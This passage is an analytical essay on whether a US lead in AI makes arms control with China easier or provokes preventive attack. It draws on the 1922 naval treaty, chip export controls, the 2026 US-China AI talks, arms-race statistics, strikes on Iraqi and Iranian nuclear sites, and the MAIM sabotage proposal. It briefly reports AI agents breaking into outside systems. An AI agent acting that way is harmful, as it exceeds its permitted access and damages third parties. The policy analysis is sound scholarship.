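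An older treaty gives the idea more support. In 1922 Japan agreed to keep a battleship fleet three fifths the size of the American or British one. It knew that the United States could outbuild it, and in return the Americans and the British promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. Japan's navy resented the ratio, and in 1934 the government gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

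### Why inspection is harder for the weaker side

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to limit arms because the monitoring needed to stop cheating also shows each side where the other's forces are and how weak they may be. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should usually prefer to agree on the same balance of forces at lower cost. But an agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring is high enough to catch cheating and low enough to be safe for the country under inspection, and often no such level exists.

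One of their main examples is Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s even though the country had already destroyed most of its banned weapons. He had some reason to fear the inspections, because American intelligence used them to eavesdrop on his security services.

The theory explains the treaties fairly well. Each side could check the test ban with its own instruments and the 1972 agreements with its own satellites. The INF Treaty needed inspectors on the ground, but by then both countries had large second-strike forces that inspections could not endanger. In the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, an accurate count of them would have helped the United States plan an attack.

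A lead in AI could therefore make an agreement harder to reach. A country that is far behind depends more on its rival's uncertainty about its capabilities, so it has more to fear from inspectors in its data centres. The leader would worry that inspectors would learn how it trains its models. It might be possible to design monitoring that reveals little more than how much compute a training run uses, which would ease both problems. But a rule about which experiments a laboratory runs, or whether its models help build their successors, would need more intrusive checks.

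### Chips and rare earths

The United States has already tried using a technological lead against China, through the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines that began in October 2022. It did not list demands that China could meet to have the controls lifted. They are therefore better evidence about slowing a rival than about leverage, at least until 2025, when China used American dependence on Chinese exports.

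China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and much else. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven of them. Shortages soon followed, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for a week. A deal that summer eased the shortages. As part of it, the United States lifted restrictions on chip-design software that it had imposed a few weeks earlier. It also let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip in China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was part of the bargain over magnets.

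At the end of September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by a firm on its blacklist. China responded on October 9 with much wider rare-earth controls that covered foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On October 30, he and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed on a truce.

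| | Conceded | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suspended the new ownership rule and port fees on Chinese ships for a year, and halved a 20% tariff | The main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines |
| China | Suspended the October rare-earth controls and its own port fees for a year, and resumed buying American soybeans | The licensing system of April 2025 |

Each side gave up its newest measure and kept its older one. China did well given its position in chips, since it made the United States withdraw a technology control. But it did not get the main chip controls lifted, and its threat did not prevent new ones for long. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, days before another meeting with Xi, the Commerce Department again restricted China's access to advanced chips, including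 chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

Washington has also gained little by offering China better chips. By May 2026 it had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, according to Lawder, but in November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" as China tried to build its own. Controls that push China towards its own chips may reduce Washington's leverage later, because China would have less need for American ones.

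American officials also had other things to lose. In June the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, found that both governments' priority at the May summit in Beijing was to keep the truce. In September the Heritage Foundation (2026) noted that the White House was still holding up more than $14 billion of arms for Taiwan, after Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip" with China. The delay may have had several causes, but the US lead in AI does not appear to have let it dictate terms.

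### The talks of 2026

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks planned for September as the first dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, following an agreement at the May summit.

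That summit was about how to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting powerful models. A month earlier, Anthropic had given selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and chain them together into an attack. Banks were hurrying to repair their networks, and American officials were worried about the financial system.

On September 20 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented this as a way to communicate, well short of a treaty. The American side kept chip controls out of the talks, although Beijing had raised them more consistently than any other issue.

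Trump and Xi agreed to the channel in Washington that week and set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts side by side. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that neither side had explained which incidents would count or what it would have to report. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

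In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include sharing best practices for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Thorbecke called the agreement Bessent described the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation, and found one line on the subject in China's official account, about preventing risks and keeping AI under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing any.

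### Lead, parity or alarm

Each side gives a self-flattering account of the talks, saying its own strength led the other to negotiate. Bessent credits the American lead. Chinese state media and commentators quoted by Asia Times in July said Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

If Bessent were right, we would expect China to have asked for limits, or at least made concessions. But the United States proposed the incident channel, and China accepted it without making any publicly known concessions. Trump's remark about guardrails fits the opposite mechanism, in which the leading country sees no need to stop. Still, being behind did not keep China from agreeing to talks. Bessent's private conversations with Chinese officials may also have given him better evidence than he has published.

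Near-parity in AI explains why Washington wanted talks, but it explains less well what the two sides agreed on. Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", and in November he complained that attackers were using dangerous Chinese models. Chinese models were good enough to cause trouble abroad, so Washington stood to gain from Chinese cooperation.

Shared alarm explains that better. The May talks followed Mythos and dealt with misuse by criminals and terrorists. The September channel is for incidents, and it came after OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems over the summer. Those break-ins came too late to explain the May decision to start talking, but they probably made a channel for incidents more attractive. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that neither country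 needs to trust the other or slow down to want AI cyber incidents contained before they spread through shared software. In the model above, alarm raises c and d, the losses each side expects from the race, which can make a deal possible whoever is ahead.

Alarm over AI made the subject worth discussing, but the wish to keep the trade truce may have done as much to produce an agreement. At the September summit, the two countries also extended the truce by two months, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that their militaries planned a memorandum on crisis communications. Leaders who want a successful summit look for announcements that commit them to little, such as a hotline with no agreed definition of an incident.

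Anthropic could reply that this tests a lead of several months, while its claim is about a lead of 12 to 24 months. It could also say that it wants influence more than treaties. Chinese companies have started to publish safety reports, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model before release. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad, growing pressure at home and the Communist Party's dislike of anything it cannot control. Chinese developers may be copying the leaders' safety practices along with their methods. That would support the idea that a leader sets an example, but the leader has to be careful itself, and it doesn't need to be two years ahead.

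A two-year lead would probably improve the terms America could get, if China thought it could not catch up. It would also make Beijing more suspicious of inspectors and Washington less willing to limit itself. The chip controls are the part of the American lead that China most wants to negotiate over. Relaxing them in return for safety limits would be the closest equivalent to giving up missiles under the 1987 INF Treaty. But the controls also keep the lead in place, and Anthropic wants them tightened.

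## Whether a lead deters the rival or provokes an attack

Advocates of racing often argue that a lead deters war, because a rival that sees how far ahead the United States is will expect to lose and so will leave it and its allies alone. Anthropic, for example, wrote that a lead of 12 to 24 months would deter aggression. But a rival that expects to fall behind permanently also has a reason to attack while it still can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, and think it most plausible when the leader cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate.

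Let D be what the rival expects to lose if the leader pulls away, q the chance that an attack would prevent this, and K the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile to the rival if

q × D > K.

A country's existing military superiority raises K, so it deters a rival, but the prospect that the country will have far better forces in a few years raises D, so it provokes an attack. An AI lead could raise D long before it raises K, because companies announce what their models can do years before armed forces have large numbers of new weapons.

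### Attacking before the window closes

In 1941 Japan attacked the United States, whose economy was roughly five times the size of its own. That summer the United States had cut off oil exports to Japan, which had been getting about 80% of its oil from there. The Americans had also started building a much larger navy, and Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength in 1941 to about 30% by 1944. The American lead made the war a disaster for Japan, but one reason Japan started it in December 1941 was that it expected the lead to grow.

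Like the oil embargo, the controls on AI chips make the rival's position worse over time. But Japan's navy would have run out of fuel in about two years, while China can make worse chips of its own, and its armed forces can operate without the best ones. The controls have also been in force for four years without provoking a war.

Germany in 1914 is a more disputed case. According to the foreign secretary's later account, the German chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, urged him that spring to start a war before Russia finished rearming, which Moltke expected to take two or three years. Many historians connect this fear with Germany's support for Austria-Hungary that July and its attack on France in August. An article in Military Strategy Magazine casts doubt on the claim that the arms race drove these decisions and attributes them to the great powers' strategies.

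### Arms races and war

Political scientists have tried to answer this question with statistics on past disputes. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, compared 99 disputes between great powers. He multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth to decide whether an arms race had come before each dispute. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race and only 3 of the other 71. He called arms races at least an early warning of war.

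Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, found serious faults in Wallace's study. Wallace had counted each pair of countries in the world wars as a separate dispute, so those two wars supplied most of the evidence. He had also multiplied the two countries' growth rates, so a build-up by one side could count as a race. If one country's forces grow by 20% a year and the other's by 2%, the product is 40, more than the 36 for two countries whose forces both grow by 6%. When Diehl repeated the study with different methods, the difference nearly disappeared.

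Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant in all of them, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. The last row of the table uses Diehl's measure on a longer list of great-power disputes.

| Study | War after an arms race | War without one |
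|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's and Sample's results are consistent with each other. With only 13 arms races in Diehl's data, the 95% interval for the war rate runs from about 8% to 50%, which easily includes Sample's 26%. A provisional count of 2,324 more recent and older confrontations between rival states gives similar figures, 21% after a mutual build-up and 8% otherwise. Wallace's 82% was far too high. Disputes that follow arms races do seem to lead to war two or three times as often as others, though about three quarters of them still end without war.

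### Why the cause is hard to find

Countries often arm because they expect a war. Hostility could then explain both the arms race and the war, and the race itself might not make war more likely. Crescenzi and Diehl made this objection to Sample in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), asking whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

These studies also look only at disputes, and a dispute means deterrence has already failed. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals arm against each other and 100 pairs do not. Among the pairs that arm, fear prevents most disputes, so only 20 occur, and 5 of them become wars. The other pairs have 60 disputes, and 6 become wars. A researcher who looks only at disputes will find a war rate of 25% after arms races and 10% otherwise, although the pairs that armed fought fewer wars.

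Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, studied strategic rivals, pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. They identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals that engaged in arms races had more disputes and more wars than those that did not, whereas deterrence would predict fewer disputes. A model that treated the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate steps also found no sign of deterrence. This is good evidence against the idea that arms races keep rivals peaceful, but weaker evidence that they cause war, because no model can fully measure how much two governments already feared each other.

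The best recent evidence for deterrence concerns military budgets. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) studied 161 countries over 75 years and found that higher spending neither provoked nor reduced conflict in the short run. A 12% increase in spending went with a 2% lower chance of conflict ten years later. Countries in the data were in conflict in 26% of years, so this would lower the figure to about 25.5%. The fall came mainly from civil wars. Between pairs of countries, the study found no significant effect on direct fighting, and found a reduction only after it included indirect conflict, such as support for the other country's enemies. The reduction was also confined to democracies, and in autocracies higher spending went with slightly more conflict.

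These results are hard to apply to AI, because a steady rise in a defence budget rarely threatens anyone with permanent defeat and so barely changes D. But Benmelech and Monteiro found that higher defence spending made wars considerably deadlier and only slightly less frequent, which weakens the case that a higher K would provide most of the deterrence.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

States have sometimes attacked a rival's project to stop it from producing a decisive weapon. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Such attacks were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the target was a dictatorship, and when their foreign policies differed widely. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation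 made little difference.

However, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes several governments that held back from attacking partly because they feared the consequences. President Kennedy's officials considered attacking Chinese nuclear plants, even with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs, but decided against it. The United States was prepared to risk war with North Korea in 1994 but made a deal instead. In the 1980s, India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. Indian officials also feared condemnation. A statistical study counts cases like these as serious consideration of an attack. It can therefore show that the threat of retaliation doesn't stop governments from planning attacks, but not that it never stops them from carrying those attacks out.

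In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) counted only two peacetime strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Neither target had nuclear weapons. Governments have considered striking countries that did, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969, but the closest to an actual attempt came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed.

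In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that the peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's nuclear program. Wartime attacks caused less delay, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came long before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law.

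### Iraq after 1981

Advocates of preventive strikes most often cite Israel's attack on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor, and Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began ten years later.

Research using Iraqi sources has changed this view. Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the attack and that the attack triggered a secret one. According to a USC Dornsife article, scientists she interviewed described the earlier effort as directionless and disorganised, and France had promised to shut the reactor down if it found signs of military use. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter also doubts that the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

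The attack had some of the effect Israel wanted. France refused to help Iraq's programme afterwards, and the Iraqis had to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Braut-Hegghammer therefore calls the effects mixed. But the new programme, though inefficient, still brought Iraq to the threshold of a weapon within a decade. The Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme, and those happened because Iraq invaded Kuwait.

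### Iran since June 2025

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran unlikely, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries openly attacked each other's territory in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign. Direct fighting, the condition in their theory, came before the bombing, so the bombing fits their theory better than their forecast.

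The campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to the bombed sites. The agency's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kilograms on June 13, 2025, which by its standard measure would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish the stockpile's size or location.

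Nuclear sites came under attack again in a second war, which began on February 28, 2026. In November the IAEA was still asking to see an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025. It did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reported on November 19 that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had accused Iran of "stonewalling". Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* describes Iran raising the possibility of enriching uranium to 90%, the level used in weapons.

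It is too early to say whether the strikes have prevented an Iranian bomb or made one more likely. They did far more physical damage than Israel's raid on Iraq. But the attacking governments know less about the programme than before, which makes it harder to tell whether another attack is needed.

A short delay might be more useful in an attack on an AI project than in one on a nuclear programme. A government that bombs a nuclear programme wants the bomb never to exist, so a year's delay only postpones the problem. A country six to nine months behind in AI could erase the leader's advantage by delaying the leader for that long, provided that its own laboratories kept working. The leader would then have strong reason to attack those laboratories in return.

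### A plan to deter racing by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. In their view, a state close to a monopoly on superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would disable the project first. They argue that if every state understands this, none will try for a monopoly. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence for much the same reasons as Katzke and Futerman, namely that the United States could not hide it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

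Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, a state starts with spying and moves up to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then missiles, then threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues believe MAIM already describes the situation, because data centres are easy to damage and hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is obeying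 the rules.

Much of this is compellence, because companies are already training frontier models. Targets complied in full with only 41% of the compellent threats that Sechser counted.

### What the threat of sabotage requires

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that also considers a regime of mutual sabotage, argues that the regime is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. It cites the cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Germany's as precedents. It also follows from the logic of threats that each side must recognise when the other has gone too far, and that an attack must not grow into a general war.

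Rivals can more easily detect a training run that needs a giant data centre than a better algorithm. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects Chinese spies to follow American work fairly well, because American laboratories are not secure enough to stop them. But influential people in China are more sceptical that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China could collect accurate information and still misjudge it. A sudden breakthrough could also surprise it. The need for rivals to see each other's progress also conflicts with advice to American laboratories to protect themselves against foreign spies. Delaney notes that if MAIM is the goal, the laboratories should stop short of the strongest security so that rivals can watch them.

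A red line is harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a nuclear attack is one unmistakable event, whereas a laboratory automates its research gradually. When METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, a watching government would have had to decide whether to act then or wait for the next doubling. The leader could also advance in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. Delaney offers two replies, drawing partly on Hendrycks and Khoja's response to critics. First, vague lines can deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it still has to be careful. Second, an attacker can start small, and the target can learn from each step what the attacker objects to.

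Nobody knows whether sabotage would work. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on enriching uranium. AI training is a better target than Iran's scattered nuclear programme because it needs enormous numbers of chips in a few places. A leader could spread training across many sites or move it underground, but that would take time and money. Hendrycks and colleagues favour covert sabotage because training runs often go wrong by themselves, which hides the attacker. But a developer that blames bad luck for a failed run learns nothing about what its rival will do next time, which weakens covert sabotage as a threat.

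More visible attacks would be more convincing but also more dangerous. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas, for example, would be an attack on American soil by a nuclear power. Both countries' nuclear weapons make an invasion of either unthinkable, and they also make threats of such strikes harder to believe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes destroying chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage. Attacks on those supply chains could be dangerous even outside American territory, because the most important factories are in Taiwan, which the United States might decide to defend.

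### How likely it is to hold

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and puts a probability on each.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will act to prevent this and delay American development by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

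Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. Raising each by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%. The estimates are one person's judgment, but the calculation shows that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step it requires is fairly likely. It may understate MAIM's effect because the second claim counts only attacks that cause a delay, and a threat that worked perfectly would never have to be carried out.

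Delaney also separates whether MAIM will happen from whether it should. A joint slowdown under threat might give researchers time to make superintelligence safe, or it might end in nuclear war. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad such a war would be, how likely researchers are to succeed without the extra time, and how much worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. Accepting the danger of sabotage could be reasonable for someone who most fears uncontrolled AI, but not for someone who most fears nuclear war.

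The threat could also make developers hurry. According to a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, when the winner takes everything, each side will launch an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from launching first. The pressure is much weaker if a rival a few months behind can still defend itself. But a leader that feared sabotage would still gain by finishing early or hiding its work, either of which would make its systems harder to check.

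The American government could lower the danger by reducing D. Delaney suggests that the instructions governing American AI models forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block attempts to build a model without that rule. Foreign governments would need some way to check this, and Delaney doubts the United States would accept such a strict limit.

### What already protects a country from attack

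The strongest evidence for deterrence comes from countries that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nobody has tried to conquer such a country or destroy its arsenal. Nuclear weapons protect a country's outlying territory much less effectively. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli-held territory in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons and their opponents had none.

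A second-strike capability gives this protection without a lead, as North Korea shows. Two countries at parity can both have one, but a lead large enough to threaten the other's would leave only the leader safe. For the United States, K is already very large because its missile submarines would survive an attack, and a better AI model adds little to it. Racing raises D, the loss China fears, more than it raises K.

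A lead that endangered China's deterrent might create a temptation to strike first with nuclear weapons. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, presents a model in which that temptation makes conventional war much less likely. A plausible reason is that both sides would be afraid to start any fight that might turn nuclear. So an unstable balance could mean fewer small wars but a greater chance that a war which did start would be catastrophic.

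Deterrence gives the United States a reason to stay close enough to the front to develop countermeasures to a rival's AI. The case for being ahead is stronger when the aim is to protect an ally. Superior American forces might persuade Beijing that an attack on Taiwan would fail, and AI could improve those forces. But that deterrence depends on the drones, missiles and ships already in the western Pacific, and skipping safety tests on a new model would not get more of them there sooner.
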